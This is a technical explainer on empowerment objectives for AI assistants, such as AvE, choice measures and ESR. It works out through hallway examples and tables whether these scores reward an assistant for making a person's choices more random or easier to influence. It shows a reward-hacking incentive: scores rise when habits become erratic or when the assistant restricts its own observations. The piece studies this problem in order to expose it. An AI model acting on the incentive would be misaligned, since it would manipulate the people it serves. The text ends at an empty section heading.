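# Empowerment estimates based on observed human behavior, and whether they reward assistants for making people erratic

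## Measuring how much control a person has

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens to it next. It is expressed in bits and is zero when the outcome is the same whatever the agent does. Researchers first proposed it as a motive that an animal or a robot might have on its own behalf. Researchers later used it to train AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment. The assistant may be a robot, a companion character in a video game, a co-pilot for a vehicle that is hard to steer, or a program that suggests text. It doesn't need a description of what the person wants, because it is rewarded for how much control the person has.

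Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with doors that she cannot open herself, and a robot operates them. Designers train the robot on records of where she goes, and its reward is higher the more closely the room she ends up in depends on her movements. Opening a second door may raise the reward, because she can then go to two places instead of one. But the reward could also rise with no change to the doors, if her habits became less settled and she took first one door and then another for no reason of her own. No experiment appears to have directly tested whether such rewards give an assistant an incentive to make people more varied, more erratic or easier to influence. Any answer has to combine derivations from the formulas with observations from experiments that had other purposes, and these two kinds of evidence do not carry equal weight.

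### The basic quantities

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the woman is standing and which doors are open. An action is something she can do in that state. The human policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that she chooses action a in state s. For example, her policy in one state might be to take the left door seven times in ten.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a choice or an outcome. For an action A with probabilities p(a), it is

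H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. A choice among four equally likely doors has two bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowledge of one variable gives about another. Between an action A and a later state S′, it is the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action:

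I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

If the woman tosses a fair coin to choose between two doors that lead to different rooms, an observer who sees only her choice learns which room she will be in, and the mutual information between her choice and her location is one bit. If both doors lead to the same room, it is zero, because the observer already knew where she would be. It is also zero if the rooms differ but a faulty robot then carries her to one of them at random, because her location still varies but no longer depends on her choice.

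Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A | S′), which is how much knowing the room reduces uncertainty about the choice. It therefore cannot exceed H(A), the entropy of the choice. When the woman's next move is certain, the mutual information is zero no matter how many doors are open.

Information theory treats the link from action to outcome as a communication channel, i.e. as a table of probabilities p(s′ | a). The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information that any set of input probabilities can produce:

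C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

With two working doors, the capacity is one bit, and the person attains it by choosing between them with a fair coin. If the robot is unreliable and she ends up in the room she did not choose one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. A fair coin still attains this maximum.

### Empowerment as a capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to what the agent's sensors register at the end of it. Later authors usually put the state in place of the sensor reading, which gives

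E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s),

where S′ is the state n steps on. One of their models was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. A plain count of actions is too crude for most purposes, though, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Capacity takes care of both problems. Where nothing happens by chance, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can reach and tell apart.

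*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening all four therefore gives the person no more empowerment than opening only B and C. In both cases the person has one bit of empowerment, counting only the places behind the doors.

The definition takes the maximum over every way of acting, including ways the person would never adopt, so her own habits don't affect the result. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information depends on the choice probabilities and the channel, whereas capacity depends only on the channel. They imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe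 the maximizing policy as a device for scoring the state, not a model of the human. An agent that seeks empowerment doesn't have to follow that policy either. It may like to have a cliff edge within reach, since jumping is one more option, and still never jump. Capacity-based empowerment is in this sense a property of the situation. It changes when someone moves the blocks, opens a door or repairs the robot, but not when the person's tastes or routines change.

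*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives two examples that show how much the maximum matters. In the first, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses evenly among them, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats. The capacity is 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the maximizing distribution gives half of the probability to the action that leads to the second state. In the second example, the agent can always bring about two distinct outcomes, but many of the longer action sequences end in a trap it cannot leave. Expressed as an effective number of outcomes, the mutual information with even choice falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, while the capacity stays at 2.

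Jung and colleagues used an even choice among actions for the comparison because an agent without a controller has no default way of acting. An observed person's default is her habitual behavior, and practical methods for training assistants use that behavior in the formula.

### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to raise what they call effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between the human's actions and future states under the policies that the human and the assistant actually follow. At a single state it is

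I_π(A; S⁺ | s),

where the subscript π marks the dependence on those policies and S⁺ is a state some random number of steps ahead. (The number of steps follows a geometric distribution with a parameter γ, and a γ closer to 1 looks further into the future.) The assistant's full objective is a discounted sum of such terms over the whole interaction, so that it has reason to act now for the sake of the person's influence later.

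Effective empowerment does not maximize over the person's ways of acting, largely for practical reasons. Developers have samples of how people currently behave, but none of how they would behave under a better policy. Exact algorithms for computing capacity also become unworkable when there are many states and long action sequences. Myers and colleagues instead estimate effective empowerment with a contrastive method, in which a network learns to tell true pairs of action and future state from mismatched ones. They also see dropping the maximum as an advantage, because the assistant then helps the person reach the states she wants to reach rather than every possible state. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. In that setting, the human's action is the next piece of text, and the assistant learns to fill in text so predictable that writing it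 would give the human little influence.

The relation between the two quantities follows from the definitions. The policy that the person actually follows is one of the ways of acting over which the maximum runs. Hence, for the same actions, the same outcome and the same horizon,

effective empowerment ≤ capacity-based empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this for people who react to events as they happen. Their maximum is over all policies that may depend on what has happened so far.

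The inequality only sets an upper limit on effective empowerment, which can rise or fall below that limit while the limit stays the same. A rise may mean that the assistant has opened up new options or that the person has begun to use the old ones differently, and a designer cannot tell which from the number alone. A score is policy-dependent if it changes with the human policy while the options stay the same, and effective empowerment is policy-dependent in two ways. The person's habits determine the probabilities of her current action. They also affect the channel, because S⁺ may lie many steps ahead and where she ends up depends on what she does after the first action. Taking the maximum over her first action alone would therefore not be enough to remove her habits from the score.

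The terminology is not settled. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the capacity-based quantity "potential" empowerment and the other "effective" empowerment. It credits the distinction to Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), which has a section on potential and actual information flow. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses "on-policy empowerment" for the mutual information under the current policy, which it treats as a lower bound on the capacity. Ji and colleagues apply their two terms to whole patterns of behavior ("skills") rather than single actions, but their illustration fits either case. A hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there, while one who maximizes effective empowerment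 takes a different trail down each time.

### Why aim at control and not at goals

The more familiar approach to assistance is to infer from a person's behavior what she wants and then help her get it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that a robot should instead keep the human's empowerment high, which it can compute from a model of what actions lead to, without using language. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, so a robot obeying them would have to understand the word "harm", whose meaning lawyers still dispute. Salge and Polani trace the core of their idea to work that Salge and colleagues published in 2014.

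In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks the human but doesn't harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam to let the human past, and it drops when the robot crowds the human. The measure therefore produces useful behavior without any rule about lasers or personal space. Salge and Polani did not offer this as a complete ethics for robots. The robot must know what the human can do and perceive, and the result depends heavily on the time horizon. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might prevent a fall but would miss anything that restricts a person now and benefits her later. They used the capacity-based measure, and they stress that it concerns the human's potential actions rather than her actual ones.

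Du and colleagues also compared empowerment directly with goal inference. In 100 trials with different goals, a simulated person started in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant considered two candidate goals, including the true one, goal inference succeeded every time and took 2.57 steps on average. Maximizing empowerment also succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps. When neither candidate was the true goal, goal inference succeeded in only 55% of trials, and when every square of the grid was a candidate, it succeeded in 50%. In the failures, the assistant typically misjudged the goal and pushed a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no more evidence about the goal.

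This is a fair argument for targeting control where goals are numerous or hard to list, with some loss of speed. It is a weaker argument for effective empowerment in particular, because the score in the grid did not depend on the simulated person's habits. Du and colleagues computed it by sampling possible movements and counting the distinct end states, assuming the person could step into any free neighboring square.

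### Two meanings of "destabilize"

The worry is that policy-dependent scores might reward an assistant for destabilizing the person it serves. "Destabilizing" can refer to two separate changes. One is that the person's choices become more random, which means the entropy of their policy rises. For example, the woman in the hallway used to go to the garden every morning, and now she picks a door at random, although her wishes haven't changed.

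Her choices also become easier for the assistant to influence. A small action, such as opening one door a moment before the other, now changes the probabilities of her choices more than before. A natural measure of this influence is the mutual information between the assistant's action and hers.

A person can become less predictable without becoming easier to influence, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who decides by tossing a coin is unpredictable, but hints have no effect on them. If they instead always take whichever door the robot opens first, the robot can predict their choice and fully control it. Effective empowerment is directly linked to randomness, because the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the person's choice. Its link to influence is less direct, because the formula has no term for how strongly the assistant sways the person. The assistant would gain from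 making the person easier to influence only if their actions then carried more information about the future.

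## How the estimators use a person's observed behavior

An assistant can gain from a change in a person's habits only if those habits affect its reward. Any measure of how much a person's actions matter needs a probability for each action. Computing capacity means finding these probabilities by searching over every way of acting. That search usually takes too much computation, so practical methods replace it with something simpler. One method simulates random actions. Others use the person's actual behavior, so their scores change with the person's habits.

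### Random action in place of habits

AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, adds a bonus to whatever reward the assistant already has:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h).

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers things unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c_emp sets the weight of the bonus E_human. The bonus depends on the person's state but not on her policy, which the assistant does not know.

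Du and colleagues define E_human as a capacity but calculate a simpler quantity. In their grid with movable blocks, the score is the logarithm of the number of distinct end states across 1,000 sampled trajectories. The end states include the blocks' positions, which only the assistant can change, so part of the score may reflect the assistant's options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, suspect that this kind of mixing between the person's options and the assistant's explains why AvE succeeded in their tests at some time horizons and failed at others.

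Counting distinct final positions doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because almost every simulated trajectory ends somewhere new. This was the case in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Du and colleagues added a co-pilot program that could override the player's commands. At each state, the program simulated ten trajectories with random actions and used the variance of the lander's final positions as the bonus.

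Variance is a rough substitute for capacity because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are, not only on how many there are. If a lander can end up at −1 or +1 with equal probability, the variance is 1 and the choice carries one bit. If it can also end up at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with all five positions equally likely, the choice carries 2.3 bits but the variance falls to 0.5. Variance also includes spread that nobody controls. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, but the AvE bonus has no such term, so random gusts of wind would raise the bonus while leaving the pilot with less control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accordingly describe what AvE computes as a proxy based on the diversity of reachable final states, not as a capacity.

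Neither defect depends on the person's habits. Random rollouts from the hallway produce the same spread whether the woman takes the left door every morning or tosses a coin. Her behavior still affects training because Du and colleagues treat the results of her actions as part of the environment, so her policy determines which states the assistant encounters and which bonuses it receives. The assistant might gain by getting her to a place with a high score. Making her erratic would increase its reward only if the erratic behavior happened to take her to such places more often.

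The label given to an empowerment score may not show whether the score depends on the person's observed policy, so readers need to check which action probabilities the calculation uses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines effective empowerment as the mutual information under the policies that all parties actually follow, and attributes this quantity to both AvE and the later method of Myers and colleagues. The definition fits the later method but not AvE, because AvE's rollouts contain no observed human policy. The paper's own calculation also departs from the definition, because its lookahead assumes that a bystander moves at random, although the bystander in the training runs plans a path to a goal.

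### Choice estimated from observed movements

AvE requires a simulator that the assistant can run forward from any state. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn just by watching. They call the assistant the "altruistic agent" and the simulated person the "leader". Learning just by watching also rules out the capacity-based measure for them, because it would require knowing the leader's possible actions, having a simulator, and searching over all the leader's possible ways of acting. They reward the assistant for the leader's "choice", meaning the variety of states the leader may reach.

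What an observer sees is what the leader does. All of their measures therefore start from the same distribution,

P(S^{t+n} = s | π_L, s^t),

which is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps, given the current state s^t and the leader's policy π_L. They assume that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it picks better actions more often but still sometimes picks worse ones.

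*Discrete choice* is the number of states that have a positive probability:

DC(s^t) = |range(S^{t+n} | s^t)|.

In principle, this count hardly depends on a person's habits, because a Boltzmann-rational leader gives every action some probability, however small, so every reachable state counts once. It does depend on them when the assistant estimates it from observations. The assistant records how often each state follows each other state, turns these frequencies into a table of transition probabilities, applies the table n times, and counts the entries that are not zero. If the assistant has never seen the woman use the garden door, the garden does not count, but after a single observed visit it counts in full, and further visits do not change that.

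A count is also impractical when there are very many states, and it discards the probabilities. *Entropic choice* keeps them:

EC(s^t) = H(S^{t+n} | s^t).

The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the count, so Franzmeyer and colleagues present entropic choice as a lower bound on discrete choice that is easier to estimate. The bound is loose when the leader has strong preferences. If the woman takes the left door seven times in ten, her entropic choice one step ahead is 0.88 bits, compared with one bit if she decided by tossing a coin. Her discrete choice is two in both cases.

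With two agents, a further problem arises. The state includes the assistant's position, so an assistant that maximized this entropy could simply move around a lot. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by conditioning on the assistant's own actions over the same period:

EC(s^t) = H(S^{t+n} | A_A^{t:t+n−1}, π_L, s^t).

By the chain rule for entropy, this equals the joint variety of states and assistant actions minus the variety of the assistant's actions alone. The subtraction removes credit for the assistant's movements but leaves the leader's policy in the formula.

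Franzmeyer and colleagues also work out how entropic choice relates to empowerment. If one takes the mutual information between the leader's action sequence and its later state, and uses the leader's own policy instead of the maximizing one, the result is

EC(s^t) − H(S^{t+n} | A^n, s^t),

where A^n is the sequence of n actions. This is effective empowerment for action sequences. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the leader did. It is zero when nothing happens by chance, and then entropic choice and effective empowerment are equal. Otherwise entropic choice is larger. When a faulty robot carries the woman to one of two rooms at random, her entropic choice is a full bit and her effective empowerment is zero. As Yang and colleagues note, the choice measures depend only on the states of the person and not on her actions. They cannot separate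 the movements she causes from the movements that happen to her.

### When the score is the entropy of the policy

Estimating where someone will be many steps ahead takes a lot of computation, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, *immediate choice*, for their larger experiments. It assumes that the assistant looks only one step ahead and that no two actions available in a state lead to the same next state. When they discuss the experiments, they add a third assumption, that the same action always has the same result.

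Writing the joint entropy of action and next state in two ways shows what these assumptions do:

H(S^{t+1} | s^t) = H(A | s^t) − H(A | S^{t+1}, s^t) + H(S^{t+1} | A, s^t).

If every action leads to a different state, an observer who sees the next state knows which action the leader took, so the second term on the right is zero. If results do not depend on chance, the last term is zero as well. Only the entropy of the action remains:

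IC(s^t) = H(π_L(a | s^t)).

The environment no longer appears in the formula, so it can affect the score only by changing the leader's probabilities. Suppose both doors in the hallway lead to the same room and the woman still takes the left one seven times in ten. Her immediate choice is 0.88 bits, the same as when the doors lead to different rooms, although which door she takes no longer matters. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions often fail in complex environments, but report that the measure still worked well in their games.

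The researchers computed the assistant's reward directly from the leader's policy, so that errors in estimating the policy would not affect the experiment. In a food-gathering game, the leader was a network that assigned each action a value, which is an estimate of the reward to expect after taking it. The researchers converted these values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the value, and used the entropy of these probabilities as the assistant's reward. In a game of tag, they computed the entropy for each of five trained versions of the leader and took the median. An assistant without access to the leader's policy would need a network that learns to predict the leader's actions from observation.

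Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between values. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the entropy is 0.84 bits. If both are worth 1 or both are worth 0, it is one bit. The score is therefore the same for two equally good options as for two useless ones, and it is lower when one option is clearly better. It still gives sensible results in the situations that Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate. It is low for a leader who has to wait beside an apple for a partner's help and high for one who can approach several apples. In the tag game, it is low while pursuers are chasing the leader and high when there are several ways to escape.

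Immediate choice is the clearest example of a policy-dependent estimator because it measures only the person's policy. In the food-gathering and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues froze the leader's policy before training the assistant, so the assistant could raise the score only by creating situations where the leader was already less decided about what to do. If the leader's policy could change, the same formula would also reward the assistant for making the leader less decided in a given situation.

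### Learning effective empowerment from recorded futures

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues put the person's action back into the calculation. Their algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates how much information the current action gives about a state that may be many steps away. They point out that earlier methods of this kind for remote control and assistive interfaces considered only one step ahead.

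ESR has no fixed horizon. For each recorded moment it draws a number of steps k with probability (1 − γ)γ^k and looks up the state that followed after that many steps. With γ = 0.9, the average is nine steps, and about three draws in ten land more than ten steps ahead. The quantity to estimate at each state is

I(A_H; S⁺ | s) = E[ log ( P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ],

where a_H is the person's action and s⁺ the later state. The numerator is the probability of that state for someone who knows her action, and the denominator is its probability for someone who does not.

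Modeling these probabilities directly is hard when a state is an image or has many parts. It is easier to learn their ratio, and ESR does so with three networks, each of which turns its input into a vector:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) encodes the current state together with the assistant's action a_R and the person's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) encodes the same state and the assistant's action, without the person's action.
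- ψ(s⁺) encodes a later state.

The networks learn by matching moments to their futures. A batch contains N recorded moments and, for each of them, a state that came later in the same recording. Let x_i be the vector for moment i and y_i the vector for its true future. Training maximizes

Σ_i [ log ( e^{x_i·y_i} / Σ_j e^{x_i·y_j} ) + log ( e^{x_i·y_i} / Σ_j e^{x_j·y_i} ) ],

which is a symmetrized form of an objective called InfoNCE. The left-hand term is large when the network can pick out, from all N futures in the batch, the one that followed a given moment. The right-hand term is large when it can pick out the moment that came before a given future. ESR applies the objective once to φ and ψ and once to φ′ and ψ.

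After enough training, the inner products of these vectors approximate log probability ratios. For a later state g,

φ(s, a_R, a_H) · ψ(g) ≈ log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / (C₁ P(g)) ],

φ′(s, a_R) · ψ(g) ≈ log [ P(g | s, a_R) / (C₂ P(g)) ],

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting one line from the other removes P(g), the overall frequency of that state, and gives the assistant's reward:

r = ( φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R) ) · ψ(g).

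Apart from a constant that does not change which assistant policy is best, this reward is the log of how much more likely the person's action made the state g. A single reward can be negative when she ends up in a state that her action made less likely. The average over many moments is the mutual information. Myers and colleagues also derived a version that does not depend on one randomly drawn future, by assuming that the vectors for future states follow a normal distribution, but it worked less well in practice.

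The batch limits how high contrastive estimates of mutual information can go. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows that InfoNCE cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates it compares. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information whenever the true value is above this limit.

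### Where the habits enter

The human policy enters the reward through φ′. This network does not see the person's action, so the best it can do is average over the actions she might take:

P(g | s, a_R) = Σ_a π_H(a | s) P(g | s, a_R, a).

Nobody gives the network the probabilities π_H. It learns the weighted average because the actions occur with those frequencies in the recordings. (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, where the actions are pieces of text, uses a pre-trained language model as a stand-in for the unknown human policy.)

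Suppose again that the woman in the hallway takes the left door seven times in ten, that the doors lead to different rooms, and that only the next room counts. An observer who has not seen her choice gives the left room a probability of 0.7. When she goes left, knowing her action raises that probability to 1, and the reward is log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits. When she goes right, the reward is log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. The average is 0.88 bits. If she settles into taking the left door nine times in ten, the average drops to 0.47 bits, though both doors work exactly as before. The assistant's reward when she goes right rises to 3.3 bits, but she goes right too rarely to keep the average from falling.

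Over a longer horizon, her later habits also affect the numerator. Her choice of door carries little information about where she is later if she tends to return to the same chair whichever door she takes, and more if she usually goes on a different long walk from each door.

Training repeats three steps until the assistant's policy stops improving. First, the person and the assistant act together, and the algorithm stores the recording in a buffer. It then updates the three networks with the contrastive objective. Finally, it updates the assistant by reinforcement learning, using r as the reward. The assistant has to observe the person's actions throughout, which Myers and colleagues list among the method's main limitations.

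If a person's habits change, φ′ still reflects the old ones to the extent that the networks train on old recordings from the buffer. Suppose the woman used to take the left door seven times in ten and now always takes the right. Her action is certain, so the true mutual information is zero. But φ′ still assigns the right room a probability of only 0.3, so the assistant receives a reward of 1.74 bits each time she goes there, until newer recordings outweigh the old ones. An assistant could therefore be rewarded temporarily for any change of habit, including a change to a more regular one. This is a deduction from the algorithm, and no one has measured the effect.

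Both φ and φ′ receive the assistant's current action. The definition of effective empowerment doesn't require this, but Myers and colleagues found that it helped learning, especially in grids with many blocks. It can also keep the assistant from being rewarded for dictating the person's choice. Suppose the woman always takes whichever door the robot signals. If the signal is part of the state or of the robot's current action, φ′ can already predict her choice, so φ adds nothing and the reward is zero. But her obedience would look like free variation, and earn a reward, if the signal were missing from the networks' input. Myers and colleagues also warn that reward hacking could result if an assistant can restrict the information in its own observations.

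### The same hallway under each measure

The table gives each measure's score in bits, looking one step ahead, for a woman facing two doors that lead to different rooms. For the two measures that count states, it shows the logarithm of the count. In the last column, the woman chooses a door, but a faulty robot carries her to one of the two rooms at random.

| Measure | Always left | Left 7 times in 10 | Fair coin | Left 7 times in 10, room random |
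|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-based empowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count of end states under random action (AvE) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrete choice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic choice | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Immediate choice | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Effective empowerment | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |

While the doors work, capacity and the AvE count do not depend on the woman's habits, and effective empowerment gives the same scores as entropic and immediate choice. When the robot is faulty, effective empowerment drops to zero because it requires her actions to make a difference, while the choice measures still count variety that has no effect or that she does not control. Effective empowerment is the best of the policy-dependent measures in this respect, but its score also rises from 0 to 1 as she goes from following a fixed routine to choosing by coin toss.

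### The case for using observed behavior

Myers and colleagues gave up the maximum partly because only samples of current behavior exist. ESR works from these samples and assumes that a person is taking actions, but it needs no list of her possible goals, no theory of how rationally she pursues them, and no simulator.

The practical reason has become weaker since 2024. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate the achievable maximum from recordings alone, even when the policy that produced the recordings is unknown. They train a set of skills (patterns of behavior) to lead to futures that are as easy as possible to tell apart. They predict where a skill would lead, without trying it out, by combining single recorded steps. They build the distribution of later states after an action from the present state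 and the distribution that follows from the next state, so steps from different recordings can form a path that nobody took. They class the 2024 method with those that measure the current policy instead of the achievable maximum, and warn that such estimates can be a very weak bound on that maximum.

Garg and colleagues developed their estimator to help an agent explore, not to help a person. It still depends on observed behavior because it penalizes skills that depart from the recorded actions. If nobody in the recordings opens the garden door, the estimator has little basis for estimating what lies behind it. Even so, it can now try to estimate the maximum without samples from better policies.

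Myers and colleagues' other reason is that an assistant should favor the futures a person seeks, rather than every future she could reach. Capacity would reward a robot for unlocking forty storerooms that the woman will never enter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the interface with the highest capacity can leave every goal the person might have out of reach, because it offers so much control over things irrelevant to those goals. They extend the warning to ESR, which also contains no goals. A person's habits may reflect her goals, but the formula does not measure whether they do.

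The argument depends on habits reflecting wishes, and in ordinary situations they can fail to. Suppose the garden door has always been stuck and the woman gave up on it years ago. Under ESR, a robot gets no reward for repairing it until she tries the handle again, while capacity would increase as soon as the door was repaired. ESR also gives full weight to a habit she would like to break. Myers and colleagues raise a different problem, which affects capacity as well. A family that decides to have a child will have fewer options for vacation travel, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent the decision for that reason.

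Myers and colleagues explain ESR geometrically, in a way that makes it look closer to capacity than it is. Each action leads to its own distribution over later states, and these distributions are the corners of a shape. They describe the mutual information as the distance from the person's average future to the farthest corner, so that helping her means making the shape larger. This equation holds when her action probabilities maximize the mutual information. For any other habits, the mutual information is the average distance to the corners, weighted by how often she takes each action. In the hallway with the seven-in-ten habit, the distances are 0.51 and 1.74 bits, and the mutual information is their weighted average, 0.88 bits. An assistant can raise that average by moving the corners apart, as when it clears an obstacle. The average also rises if the corners stay fixed and she spreads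 her choices more evenly between them.

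## When the score rises because choices become more random

When a person spreads her choices more evenly over the same options, her effective empowerment can rise even though she can't do anything new. The formula determines how large this gain is and when it disappears. Figures below without a named source are original calculations from the definitions. They describe the incentive an assistant would have if its estimates were accurate, not how trained assistants have behaved.

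### The two parts of the score

The form of mutual information that shows this incentive most directly starts from the person's action A in state s:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

The action entropy, H(A | s), measures how unpredictable her choice is to someone who knows the present situation. The leftover entropy, H(A | S′, s), measures how unsure that observer still is after seeing the outcome. The score therefore rises as her choice becomes harder to predict and falls as the outcome reveals less about what she chose.

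In the equivalent outcome form, H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s), variety in the later states raises the score, and uncertainty about the result of a known action lowers it. Belikov uses this form for an agent that collects the reward itself, so the agent learns to seek situations with many possible continuations and to prefer actions whose results it can foresee. When the reward goes to an assistant instead, the person's unpredictability becomes a source of reward for the assistant.

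Neither form includes the reason for a choice. A woman who picks between two doors by tossing a coin gets the same score as one who follows wishes the assistant cannot see, as long as each woman uses the two doors equally often.

The action entropy depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose a woman takes the left door on dry days and the right door on wet days, and the state includes the weather. She uses both doors often over a year, but the weather determines her choice each morning, so her score is zero. Belikov gives the similar case of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. If the assistant has no record of the weather, the woman's choices look random and can score up to one bit. When the state does include the circumstances, a person gets credit for choosing unpredictably but not for responding reliably to them.

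### A door the woman almost never uses

Suppose the woman in the hallway takes the left door 99 times in 100 and tries the right door once. The right door is locked, so she has to turn back and go left. Only the room she ends up in counts. Her action entropy is 0.081 bits. The leftover entropy is also 0.081 bits, because she always ends up in the left room and an observer there cannot tell which door she tried first. Her effective empowerment and capacity-based empowerment are both zero.

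The robot now unlocks the right door. Her choice can be inferred from the room, so the leftover entropy drops to zero and effective empowerment rises to 0.081 bits. Capacity rises from zero to one bit.

Finally, her habits change and she begins to choose a door by flipping a fair coin. The doors are the same, so the capacity stays at one bit, but effective empowerment rises by another 0.919 bits.

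| Right door | Her habit | Action entropy | Leftover entropy | Effective empowerment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Left 99% | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocked | Left 99% | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Unlocked | Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this sequence, the change in her habits adds about eleven times as much to the score as the unlocked door, although only the unlocked door lets her go somewhere new. Under the capacity-based measure, the robot would earn its whole reward by unlocking the door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the unused part of the capacity, here 0.919 bits, the "capacity margin". They point out that someone pursuing a goal has no reason to use all of the influence available, so the margin is not a deficiency in the person's behavior. But an assistant trained on effective empowerment still has an incentive to shrink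 it.

The comparison depends on the order of events. If she starts tossing a coin while the door is still locked, the score stays at zero, and unlocking the door afterwards adds a full bit. The bit requires both an open door and varied choices, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. The robot therefore gains more from the same repair when the person is undecided. Unlocking the door adds one bit for a woman who tosses a coin, 0.88 bits for one who goes left seven times in ten, and 0.081 bits for one who goes left 99 times in 100.

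The leftover entropy keeps the score at zero while the door is locked. Immediate choice is the action entropy alone, so it would reward her for tossing a coin even then. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that different actions often lead to different states in navigation environments, but a locked door is an ordinary exception, and one in which a person needs help.

### Small changes in settled habits

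A small increase in randomness raises the score most for people whose habits are most fixed. When both doors work, the score changes as follows.

| How often she goes left | Effective empowerment | Gain if she goes left one percentage point less often |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.081 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.061 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.031 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 0.012 |
| 51% | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

If p is the probability of the less common choice, the slope of the score is log₂((1 − p)/p). The slope is zero when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An assistant that could make anyone's less common choice one percentage point more likely would gain about five times as much from the woman who makes her usual choice 99% of the time as from the woman who does so 70% of the time.

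People whose choice is completely fixed score zero whether the right door is locked or open, and they may not be unusual. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that rational pursuit of a goal tends toward choices that leave nothing to chance, while maximizing this kind of information requires randomization. They call the two "opposite activities".

An assistant may not easily discover this slope, even though it is steep. With accurate estimates, the robot's reward is 0.01 bits each time the woman at 99% goes left and 6.64 bits each time she goes right. The rare large rewards make the average very noisy. To tell a 99% habit from a 98% habit by the average reward alone, with a gap of two standard errors, the robot would need about 1,100 visits under each habit. A switch to coin tossing would be obvious after a few visits, because the reward would then be exactly one bit every time. Large shifts are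 therefore much easier to learn from, even though small ones raise the average reward most per percentage point.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses the link between predictability and low empowerment to train an assistant that takes over predictable text, such as the boilerplate code found in almost every program. The training method selects the longest stretch of upcoming text whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold, and teaches the assistant to write that stretch. The person then takes over where the next step is harder to predict.

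This raises the entropy of the person's actions by changing which decisions she faces, and it can leave her just as predictable at each of them. That is much more benign than making her erratic, but the score alone can't be used to tell the two apart. Predictable choices can also be important. A programmer who always writes a check for a backup before deleting files is highly predictable at that point, but the check may be the most important line in the program.

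### Where the gain stops

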